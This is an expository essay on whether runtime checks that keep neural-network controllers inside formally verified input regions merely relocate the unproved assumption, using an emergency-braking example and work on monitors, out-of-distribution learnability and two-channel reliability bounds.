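# Whether runtime envelope detection only moves the unverified assumption

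## Verified regions and the check that guards them

A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned in training, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers can test a network meant for a car, an aircraft or a robot on many inputs, but it may still fail on one they didn't try. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that the network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that set, so engineers often run a second program that checks each input during use and hands control to something safer when the input falls outside. Critics object that this second program usually has no proof of its own, so the unverified assumption has only moved from the network to the check. The strength of this objection depends on what the proof covers and what the check does.

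### What a proof about a network covers

Write N for the network, φ for the property that engineers want (for instance "the steering error stays below a safe limit"), and V for a set of inputs. The theorem then has the form

$$\text{for every input } x \in V,\quad N(x) \text{ satisfies } \varphi .$$

V is the *verified region*. The theorem applies only when x is in V. Outside V, the network may work perfectly well or fail badly, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

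One common way to get such a theorem is bound propagation. The method takes a whole range of inputs, pushes it through the network layer by layer, and arrives at a range that the output cannot leave. If that range fits inside the safe limit, every input in the set is safe. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At each position on the road they took one image in clear conditions and one in, say, fog, and let the region consist of every blend of the two:

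$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

The bound covers every value of s, whereas a test campaign can try only finitely many. This difference matters in practice, because when bounds were computed only at the captured conditions, the check cleared a network whose worst case lay at an intermediate strength.

A region can also be a simple geometric shape. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and return one of five pieces of advice. After rescaling the inputs, they proved that every input within a distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) gets the advice "clear of conflict", where the distance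 is the sum of the differences in the five coordinates. They proved 177 regions of this kind, but for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. A reader therefore needs to know both the region a proof covers and the property it guarantees there.

An invented example will make the later arguments easier to follow. Suppose a network controls a car's emergency braking, and engineers have proved that it always brakes early enough to stop short of an obstacle, provided that the speed is at most 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.7, roughly a dry road. The verified region is

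$$V = \{(v, \mu) : 0 \le v \le 30,\ \mu \ge 0.7\}.$$

The friction condition is there because stopping distance depends on friction. Under ideal braking, a car's stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 m/s, that is about 66 metres with friction of 0.7 and about 115 metres with friction of 0.4. A network that times its braking well for friction of 0.7 can hit the obstacle when friction is 0.4.

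The car measures speed almost directly, by counting wheel rotations. It has to infer friction from things like air temperature, small slips of the wheels and the look of the road surface, and the inference can be wrong. Any check in the car has to use this estimate, although the proof concerns the road's actual friction.

### Why the verified region falls short of the world

Verified regions are small partly because verifying even a simple network is computationally hard. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note that the computation required by Reluplex, an early and influential verifier, grows exponentially with the size of the network, which in practice limits it to bounded local regions. Ghalan and colleagues got around this by training small networks to imitate a larger one and verifying only the small ones. Even so, their proofs cover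 only a simulated car holding 20 mph on two roads, where the network controls only the steering.

A less obvious reason is that a verifier needs a mathematical description of the conditions in the region, and many conditions do not have a good one. Ghalan and colleagues dropped rain from their study because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent. Rain can therefore be missing from V even if the network drives well in it. They also tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog images reasonably well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, so a proof about the formula would not have shown how the network behaves in that fog. Drawing a very large region around each clear image does not help, since a region wide enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that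 no camera could form.

A verifier can leave part of a network's input domain uncertified, either because the network is wrong there or because the verifier cannot decide. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) let a large model interpret images and instructions but routed every action through a small network, which they could verify over its entire input domain. The verifier certified 99.4 percent of that domain in a toy two-dimensional task and 78.9 percent for an indoor robot with eleven laser distance readings. These percentages measure volume, not how often the robot encounters those inputs. The certificate is statistical, with a target of at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume containing violations, at 99.99 percent confidence. On a physical robot, the researchers certified 77.1 percent of the domain, and the runtime safeguard was active in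 only 7.8 percent of steps.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), current European aviation guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, the full set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. If the braking network's makers intend to sell the car in Norway, that domain includes ice. V does not include ice, so something else has to handle the part of the domain outside V.

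### From sensor reading to action

That something is a loop, which the car runs many times a second. In the braking example it goes like this:

1. The sensors deliver a reading, here a speed and the raw signals from which a program estimates friction.
2. A program called the *envelope detector* decides whether to treat the current input as inside V. The obvious rule is to accept if the measured speed is at most 30 and the estimated friction is at least 0.7.
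3. If the detector accepts, the network's command goes to the brakes.
4. If the detector rejects, the *fallback* takes over. It might slow the car at once to a speed that is safe on ice, or pass control to a much simpler controller.

The *accepted set* A contains all the inputs that the detector passes to the network. The proof covers the network in use exactly when A lies inside the verified region V, because the theorem then holds for every input that reaches the network. A detector with this property is *complete*. The fallback needs a separate argument because it acts where the proof does not apply.

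When an input leaves the certified region, the safeguard that Corsi and colleagues built checks the network's action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the safeguard on, but collided in 27.8 percent of runs with it off. They say the guarantee carries over to the physical robot as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

Christensen and colleagues describe a different design for aircraft, in which a network replaces an advisory table too large for the aircraft's computers. The designers divided the input space into boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that the network agrees with the table. Where the proof failed, they stored the original table entries. During flight, a check module searches the stored boxes first and runs the network only if the input is in none of them. The fallback is therefore the correct answer, and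 a lookup is enough to detect when it is needed. Few systems have these advantages. A braking network, for example, has no table of correct responses to ice and no list of boxes in which to look up a road.

A detector can make two kinds of error. Suppose rain has lowered the friction to 0.4 and the estimator returns 0.75. The detector accepts the input, and the network brakes as if the road were dry. This is a *missed detection*, an input outside V that reaches the network. Now suppose the road is dry, with friction of 0.8, and the estimator returns 0.65. The detector rejects the input and the car slows down unnecessarily, which is a *false alarm*.

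Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) write in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". This is right as far as the proof goes, but it assumes that the fallback is safe, and sudden braking in dense traffic may not be. False alarms also make the system less useful. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off for a network that finds runways in landing images. The network erred on about 20 percent of 2,212 test images. Three monitors in series caught nearly half of those errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31 percent of the whole test set. These figures give an idea of how much correct output a cautious monitor can reject, but they do not measure completeness,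 because the study counted network errors rather than inputs outside a verified region.

The literature often confuses inputs outside V with *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the data on which the network trained. An out-of-distribution input may or may not lie outside V. If the braking network trained on years of motorway driving, a speed of 33 m/s is familiar to it but outside the verified region, because the proof stops at 30. A crawl at 2 m/s over unusually grippy asphalt may be absent from the training data but is inside the region. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64 percent of the images in the runway training set fell within the operating conditions they had specified, so the training data and the permitted conditions already differed before anything was proved. Ruchkin and colleagues note that if a car meets an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign, it is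 unclear how far that undermines a proof that the car will not collide. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is useful, but it does not establish whether an input lies inside V.

### Where the guards came from

The idea of checking a proof's conditions during use is older than its application to neural networks. In ordinary software verification, engineers often prove that a component behaves correctly on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, pointed out that nobody can confirm such an assumption until the surroundings are fixed, and proposed monitoring it after deployment. Because the software library that delivers inputs can change their format on the way, they added a second verification step to make sure that the monitor's alarms correspond to violations of the assumption.

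Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu brought this reasoning to deep learning in 2018, using the example of a car that must stop for a red traffic light. They split the system into two parts, each with its own claim to prove. For the brakes and the vehicle, the claim was that the car stops within three seconds whenever the classifier's output is "red". For the network, it was that every image within a certain distance of a known example gets the same label as that example. Together the two claims imply that the car stops for a red light, but only for images inside the proved regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues called the resulting evidence "conditional" and said engineers would have to turn the conditions into "run-time guards" that watch for inputs outside them and trigger fail-safe actions. Their white paper proposes the guards in a few sentences and leaves open how a guard could reliably tell that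 an image lay outside the proved regions.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a follow-up by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, shows part of the difficulty. It analyses an aircraft taxiing system without its network and computes which sequences of network outputs would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. In principle, a monitor in the flight software could enforce that condition. But the condition depends on the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft does not know and uses a vision network to estimate. The paper therefore proposes a monitor that uses only the network's estimates. This monitor has to be stricter because it has less information. The braking car has the same problem because it does not know the true friction.

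By 2025 the runtime check had become a standard part of the architecture. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe monitoring as the way to ensure that design-time assumptions stay valid throughout operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves some of the verification to runtime. A lightweight module computes which states the system could soon reach and verifies the safety conditions only for those states.

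Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They treat the monitor as the runtime counterpart to design-time proofs and assumptions, and place it between a capable learned controller and a simple verified one. The learned controller stays in control only while the conditions behind the safety argument hold. They caution that some verified properties depend on future behaviour or on physical states that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to check in the time available.

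The assumptions about sensing that such a monitor relies on also tend to go unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems, and sorted them by type. Sensing and perception made up 8.5 percent of the labels, compared with 53.8 percent for assumptions about the mathematical model. They suggest that many of the analyses take accurate sensing for granted. For the braking car, that would mean assuming that an estimate of 0.75 comes from a road with friction of at least 0.7.

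## The case that a detector only moves the unproved assumption

A system with an envelope detector is safe if three claims are true:

1. The network satisfies φ on every input in V.
2. Every input that the detector accepts lies in V, that is, A ⊆ V.
3. The fallback acts safely on every input that the detector rejects.

Together these claims are enough, because every input goes either to the network, where the theorem covers it, or to the fallback.

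Of these claims, only the one about the network comes with a theorem. Grant for the moment that the fallback is sound, so that everything turns on completeness. The engineers relied on an unproved claim before they added the detector, and they rely on one now. If U is the set of inputs that the car meets in use, the two claims are

$$\text{without a detector: } U \subseteq V, \qquad \text{with a detector: } A \subseteq V .$$

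Without a detector, the braking car's safety proof assumes that the car never meets a road with friction below 0.7 and never exceeds 30 m/s. Adding a detector replaces this with the assumption that the detector never accepts such a road or speed. According to the *regress argument*, a detector that hasn't been proved complete therefore moves the gap in the proof without closing it.

The objection is logically correct, since the system's safety cannot be derived without assuming that the detector is complete. How much this matters depends on which of three complaints the critic is making, and each needs a different answer. The critic may mean that the checking never ends because every detector needs another, that moving the assumption achieves nothing, or that moving it achieves something but still leaves an assumption that somebody has to defend.

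For the car to be safe in use, the detector only has to be right about the inputs the car meets, so U ∩ A ⊆ V is enough. This follows from the old claim, U ⊆ V, because if every input the car meets is in V, so is every one of those the detector accepts. The old claim does not follow from the new one. So for the same car on the same roads, adding a detector, even a bad one, can only make the coverage claim weaker.

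This gain is smaller than it looks. The detector adds a new claim about the fallback, and every false alarm puts the fallback in charge in a situation where the proof covered the network. A manufacturer that would never have sold a dry-road braking system in Norway may also sell it there once it has a detector. U then grows to include ice, and the old claim about dry roads is no longer a fair comparison.

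### Whether the checking ever ends

The idea of an endless chain has some basis in practice, because monitors themselves need verification. Sokolsky and colleagues worked with software contracts of the form "if the inputs meet the assumption, the outputs meet the guarantee". Monitoring adds the clause "if the inputs break the assumption, an alarm sounds". Their small example program adds up the distance along a GPS track. The assumption is that each line of input holds a time, a latitude and a longitude, and that the times never run backwards.

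The monitor is built from the program's own source code, so it receives each value only after a software library has read and converted it, but the contract concerns the raw input. A second verification step therefore checks that the monitor permits every input sequence that the assumption permits.

This step proves V ⊆ A, so no valid input sets off a false alarm. Completeness is the opposite inclusion, A ⊆ V, and their own example shows that it can fail, because some malformed inputs pass the monitor. They point out that one could find these inputs by comparing the formal descriptions of the assumption and the monitor, but they leave a precise account to future work. The monitor did need a proof, but the proof that it raises no false alarms is not the one the regress argument demands.

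A recent NASA project took the chain further. Its engineers write monitors for drones and other experimental vehicles in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether a monitor enforces the property the engineers intended from the question of whether the compiled code behaves as the monitor's definition requires. To answer the second question, they built CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the original and the C version give the same outputs on the same inputs.

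The extra check exposed memory errors and incorrect code in the compiler's output. In one case, a compiled function for the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, where the definition gives 0. A fault like this could make a monitor miss the event it was built to detect, however carefully an engineer had written the monitor.

CopilotVerifier also relies on unverified assumptions, which Scott and colleagues list. They trust Clang, the compiler that prepares the C code for analysis, and Crucible, a library that models what the prepared code does. They trust their own encoding of Copilot's rules, which they could check only through careful engineering and manual comparison with an interpreter. They trust users to write well-behaved responses to the alarms. They verify the code with compiler optimisation off, so they also rely on Clang to preserve its meaning if users turn optimisation on for the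 version that flies.

So the chain stops after a few links, at parts that are unproved but have a track record. Clang is a heavily tested compiler, and Copilot generates code from a small, well-understood part of C. Another tool based on Crucible has run on a large number of problems from a verification competition. Tests, proofs, reviews and experience in service can all support a detector. The version of the regress argument in which the chain never ends depends on the false assumption that only another detector can.

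*Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) proves that its monitor catches every deviation from a program's specification and never raises a false alarm, provided the user establishes the proof's assumptions. A critic can accept this theorem and reply that even this guarantee depends on something unproved, as they predicted.

### Proofs, models and physical roads

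An old argument implies that some assumption about the physical machine must always remain unproved. In *Program Verification*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which run on physical machines and cause things to happen. Deduction can establish what an algorithm does, but a running computer is a physical system, and people can learn about physical systems only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

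On this argument, the completeness claim for the braking car has two parts. The first is that the program accepts an input only if the measured speed is at most 30 and the estimated friction is at least 0.7, which engineers can prove from the code. The second is that the actual friction is at least 0.7 whenever the estimate is. This can't be deduced from the code because it depends on tyres, water, temperature and the condition of the sensors.

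Research on verified monitors makes the same distinction between what is proved and what is assumed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds on ModelPlex, a method that derives runtime checks from a mathematical model of a physical system. A ModelPlex theorem guarantees that the system is safe if the check holds for the current sensor measurements and control choices. The theorem does not establish that the model faithfully represents the actuators and the environment, which engineers can determine only by measuring. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for learned controllers, since verification always relies on models and assumptions that engineers fixed at design time.

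Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) said the article attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about how a program would run on hardware. Fetzer conceded that the phrase "conclusive absolute verification" might not appear in the literature, but maintained that publications by Hoare and Dijkstra contained the idea. Fetzer added that the aim was to stop people from pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

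In the main reply, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Barwise (1989) accepted that nobody can prove a physical computer correct, and observed that the same is true of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a satellite's orbit, for example, is a theorem about a model of the satellite, and people are justified in trusting it when they have good evidence that the model fits. Barwise called treating a model as the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that both camps in the dispute had committed it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the verified interface is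 the one they wanted, among other things.

This reply shows that a detector isn't worthless just because it is unproved, since by that standard a proof about a bridge would be worthless too. It doesn't show that any particular detector is good, and Barwise's article gives defenders of detectors reason for caution. Barwise argued that computers are among the things we model best, since we built them and know how they work. Their surroundings and users are far harder to model, and many bugs in finished programs come from situations that nobody anticipated. An envelope detector has to recognise precisely those situations. We have much better grounds for trusting Clang than for trusting a friction estimator, even though we trust both without proof.

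### When the move is a gain

There is reason to doubt that exchanging the old assumption for the new one improves anything, because engineers tend to use a monitor where a proof has failed. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed monitoring the outputs of the taxiing aircraft's vision network because they judged it infeasible to prove that those outputs would always meet the required condition. The network is too complex, and the camera and surroundings are too hard to model. This difficulty carries over to a detector for such a condition.

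Moving the unproved assumption helps if the new assumption is weaker than the old one, has better evidence for it, or fails on different occasions. The new assumption may meet one of these conditions but not the others.

As long as the roads stay the same, the coverage claim is automatically weaker than the assumption it replaces, but the difference may be negligible. The coverage claim is more promising on evidence, because an estimator can be tested on a wet track a thousand times, while nobody can test the claim that a car will never meet ice in fifteen years of use. It may even be possible to establish a high probability that a simple enough detector has no faults. But the test results are evidence only for conditions like those on the track, so they give the least support for surfaces that nobody thought to try.

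The test of different occasions asks how often the detector fails when it is needed. Let p be the share of journeys that leave the verified region, and let m be the share of those journeys on which the detector misses it. The network then runs without a proof on a share

$$p \times m$$

of all journeys, where before it was p. The whole benefit lies in m. A detector's overall accuracy says almost nothing about m: if one journey in a thousand meets a slippery road, a detector that accepts everything is right 99.9 percent of the time, and its m is 1.

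Whether a detector makes a car safer depends partly on how often the fallback crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million journeys meet a slippery road, and that the network on its own crashes on 100 of these and never on dry roads. A detector that misses 100 of the 1,000 leaves about 10 of those crashes. Counting false alarms, the fallback takes over on 10,000 journeys. If it crashes once in 1,000 journeys, it adds 10 crashes, and the total drops from 100 to about 20. If it crashes once in 100, it adds 100, and the total rises to about 110, so the car would be safer without the detector.

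The GPS program of Sokolsky and colleagues is a small, clear example of moving an unproved assumption with no gain. They wrote two versions. One reads the input number by number and ignores line breaks. The other reads line by line, keeping the first three numbers on each line and discarding the rest. They then considered two ways the input might depart from its format.

Suppose an upgraded sensor starts to add an altitude to each point. The number-by-number version reads the altitude as the next point's time, and that time as a latitude. These values are likely to break the monitor's rules and set off a stream of alarms. The line-by-line version ignores the altitude and computes the right distance. Now suppose the line breaks disappear instead. The number-by-number version is unaffected. The line-by-line version reads the whole track as a single line, keeps only the first point and returns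 a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because it receives the same single point as the program, which is valid.

Here the way the library reads a line causes both the program and its monitor to fail. Anyone who assumed that the monitor would catch bad input was only restating the old assumption. A braking network and a friction estimator that depend on the same camera could likewise fail together if the lens fogs up.

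A method from Ruchkin and colleagues reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each assumption behind a proof gets its own monitor, which outputs a probability that the assumption holds, and the method combines these probabilities into a single confidence that the proof applies. In trials with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined figure predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did. Engineers can check the probabilities, because an assumption should hold in about nine out of ten cases where its monitor outputs 0.9. The researchers also prove limits on how far off the combined figure can be.

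Those limits still depend on three conditions. The model must account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, a broken assumption must usually lead to failure, and the rule for combining the probabilities must be accurate or err on the cautious side. Each could be false in a given vehicle. The probabilities are also relative to some mix of circumstances, so a monitor calibrated on one mix of roads may be badly wrong on another. Even so, this is better than a bare assumption that the car will stay inside V, because the conditions are explicit and people can look for evidence about them.

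### What a detector cannot learn from examples

The regress argument is stronger when the detector is itself machine-learned. Engineers use machine learning when they can collect examples of acceptable inputs but can't write down what makes them acceptable. Hodge and colleagues describe two boundaries that such a detector might have to find. The first is the edge of the intended domain, which excludes Chinese traffic signs if the car was built for Europe. The second is the edge of what the network has learned. A rare European sign is within the intended domain, but the network may not have learned it if it appears in only a few training images.

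The relevant theory deals with out-of-distribution inputs, which are not the same as inputs outside V. But it applies to envelope detection whenever engineers have only examples from inside V and want the detector to infer the rest. Computer scientists have long known that this is awkward. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Leslie Valiant, a founder of learning theory, who remarked in 1984 that one can describe the distribution of elephants' attributes, but "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

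The setting is as follows. A learner receives examples from an inside distribution and none from the outside distribution. In use, a share p of the inputs comes from outside. If the resulting detector rejects a share a of the inside inputs and accepts a share m of the outside ones, its error rate, or *risk*, is

$$R = (1-p)\,a + p\,m .$$

The real pair of distributions is unknown but belongs to some collection of candidates. Detection is *learnable* for that collection if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk whichever pair is real.

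*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is impossible if the collection contains every pair of distributions. Part of the reason is that the two distributions can overlap, and when the same input can come from inside or outside, no detector gets it right both times. But the paper also proved an impossibility result for collections in which the two distributions never overlap. This result covers detectors from any class with a finite *VC dimension*, a standard measure of flexibility that counts how many points a class of classifiers can sort in every possible way. It requires two mild conditions: for each input, some detector in the class rejects it, and the detectors can accept unlimited numbers of inputs. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary learning, with examples from both sides, a finite VC dimension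 normally guarantees that learning succeeds, but this guarantee doesn't hold without outside examples.

For standard fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, so detection is learnable for them in principle. In the simplest finite case, however, the hypothesis class must contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs, which leaves the learner no basis for generalising. They obtain positive results for narrower collections of distributions, for example when images from outside the training distribution differ clearly in content and style from those inside it. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

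Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed a possible source of the trouble by allowing any detector instead of a restricted class. They also relaxed the standard of success from *uniform* to *non-uniform* learnability. Uniform learnability means that one can fix in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. With non-uniform learnability, the learner must still succeed eventually, but the number of examples may depend on the case and have no limit known beforehand.

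Garov and Chaudhuri show that if all one knows is that the inside and outside distributions are disjoint, detection is not learnable even in the relaxed sense. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many candidate pairs, which disagree about the points between the examples. A learner risks missing many outside inputs if it accepts those points, and rejecting nearly everything if it doesn't. No rule can guarantee a risk below p(1 − p) for all disjoint pairs, where p is the fraction of inputs that come from outside. If p is 10 percent, this bound is 9 percent. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10 percent, so in the worst case learning from examples lowers the risk by at most one percentage point.

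Detection becomes learnable if outside inputs are known in advance to lie further than some distance τ from inside ones. The learner can then draw a ball of radius τ around each example and accept any input that falls in a ball. No outside input can be in one, and the balls cover more of the inside region as examples accumulate. This works in the relaxed sense, and also in the strict sense if the inside region has a known maximum size. A similar result holds without a gap if the density of inside inputs, or of outside ones, varies smoothly enough and to a known degree. Either condition limits how much of the two distributions can lie close together at the border.

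A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a learner that assumes convexity can safely accept everything between its examples. This works in one dimension but can fail in two or more. Garov and Chaudhuri illustrate the failure with a disc where nearly all the inside inputs fall on the rim and only a tiny share ε fall in the interior. Joining any finite number of examples gives a polygon that meets the rim only at its corners, so the detector never accepts an outside input but rejects all but a share ε of the inside ones. Assuming also that inputs do not pile up on the boundary in this way makes detection learnable in the relaxed sense, though still not in the strict one.

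Each of these successes depends on an assumption about inputs the learner has never seen. The radius τ is a property of the outside distribution and cannot be determined from the examples. The assumption is also false for the braking car. Friction varies continuously, so there is no gap for a detector to use between a road at 0.699, which is outside V, and a road at 0.701, which is inside.

Ben-David and colleagues reach a similar point by supposing that the true region belongs to a known class of candidate regions. The learner can then accept only those inputs that lie in every candidate consistent with the examples. If the candidates are rectangles in speed and friction, the learner accepts the smallest rectangle around the examples, which can never extend beyond the true one. With enough examples, this rectangle approximates the true region with low overall error. They give exact conditions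 for which classes allow this, including the harder case in which the detector's own region must be one of the candidates. But if the true region is a rectangle with a hole in it, perhaps because the network fails on one kind of road surface, the smallest rectangle may cover the hole. The guarantee is then lost, and the learner cannot tell from the examples that the class was wrong.

Two further results show that some such assumption is logically necessary, so better algorithms would not remove the need for it. *Learning to Test* (2026), a study of detecting instability in dynamic systems, constructs two systems, one acceptable in deployment and one not, that behave identically in all the conditions for which there are data. Any test based on those data must therefore raise the alarm equally often for both. If it wrongly flags the acceptable system 5 percent of the time, it catches the unacceptable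 one at most 5 percent of the time.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extends the idea to detectors that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs during use. Again there are two possible worlds. In one, the inside inputs have drifted and are harmless; in the other, outside inputs have mixed in, and the stream looks the same. If a method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α in the harmless world, and a share π of the stream comes from outside in the other, the method can retain at most a fraction

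$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of its detecting power in the worst case. With α at 5 percent and π at 10 percent, κ is about 34 percent. Collecting more unlabelled data during use doesn't get around this.

The regress argument's premise, that examples from inside a region cannot by themselves prove a detector complete, is true for learned detectors. A proof also needs an assumption about what lies outside the region, and that assumption is now the unproved claim. It may still be a better assumption than the original one. An engineer might have good physical reasons to believe that two kinds of input lie far apart, and those reasons would count as evidence in the way Barwise described.

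These theorems all concern a learner that has to guess a boundary from examples, and their proofs describe two worlds with the same examples but different boundaries. None of them applies to a region that is explicitly defined, such as V when it is given by v ≤ 30 and μ ≥ 0.7. A program can check v and μ against these limits and classify the pair correctly even if it appeared in no data set, provided that the program receives the true values.

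## The reply that a detector can be simple enough to trust

If engineers can write down the verified region, the detector for it can be tiny. In the braking example, it makes two comparisons, one for speed and one for estimated friction. A reviewer can read that program in a minute, while nobody can read the network's weights and work out what it will do on ice. Defenders of detectors accept that completeness is still an unproved assumption, but they argue that an assumption about a very simple program can support much stronger claims than one about a network.

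Littlewood and Rushby (2012) gave this reply its strongest form in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They studied conventional safety systems that pair a complicated component with a simple one, and worked out how much the simple one adds to the reliability an assessor can claim for the two together.

### Two ways to shut down a reactor

The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant whose protection system one of the two helped to assess in the early 1990s. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system's software has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests the system's hardware and manages its backup equipment. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and is far simpler.

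Nobody thought it plausible to claim that 100,000 lines of code contained no faults, so the primary system was required to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per *demand*, meaning each occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The hard-wired system was simple enough that someone might claim it had no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as very likely. Littlewood and Rushby proposed assigning a probability to the hard-wired system having no design faults and combining it with the software's failure probability.

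They call a component *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. Perfection differs from correctness, which means meeting detailed requirements that may themselves contain mistakes. A component that might be perfect is "possibly perfect", and its *probability of imperfection* is the probability that it has a design fault that could cause a critical failure.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same job. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that have a fault. A component with a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ either has no such fault and never fails, or has one and may fail often, so the number is not a rate of one failure per thousand demands.

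Such a number is attractive because testing alone can confirm only modest reliability. Rushby notes in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that testers can measure failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, but would need 114,000 years to confirm the rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour required of critical aircraft functions. If engineers could legitimately multiply two modest claims, they could reach figures that they could never test directly.

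### The bound, step by step

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Suppose for now that both numbers are known. On any demand there are four possibilities:

- A works and B is perfect. The system is safe.
- A works and B is imperfect. The system is safe because A works.
- A fails and B is perfect. The system is safe because B works.
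- A fails and B is imperfect. The system may fail.

Only the last case contributes to the probability of failure, so

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{system fails} \mid A \text{ fails, } B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(A \text{ fails, } B \text{ imperfect}).$$

Nobody knows the first factor. Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, its worst possible value, which amounts to assuming that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. The second factor splits in the usual way:

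$$P(A \text{ fails, } B \text{ imperfect}) = P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ imperfect}).$$

The argument depends on what happens next. Whether B has a fault is a fact about its design, and it is the same on every demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The conditional probability is simply p_A, and

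$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B .$$

If the software fails on one demand in a thousand and there is one chance in a hundred that the simple channel is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The true figure may be much lower, because this bound assumes that an imperfect channel catches none of the software's failures, while a simple channel with one obscure fault would probably still catch most of them.

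### Why two reliable channels don't multiply

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be easier than reasoning about perfection, but it is valid only if the failures are independent. In that case, two channels that each fail on one demand in a thousand would both fail on one in a million. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume independence. Some demands are harder than others, so when channel A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and channel B is more likely to fail as well.

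The error can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 percent of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each channel then has a failure probability of 10⁻³, and multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶. The actual probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times as high, even though the channels fail independently of each other on any given hard demand.

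In general, if q_A and q_B are the two failure probabilities,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_A \times q_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where θ_A and θ_B describe how the difficulty of a demand varies for each channel. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both, and assessors usually have no way to estimate it. The bound with p_B has no such term because imperfection does not vary from one demand to the next.

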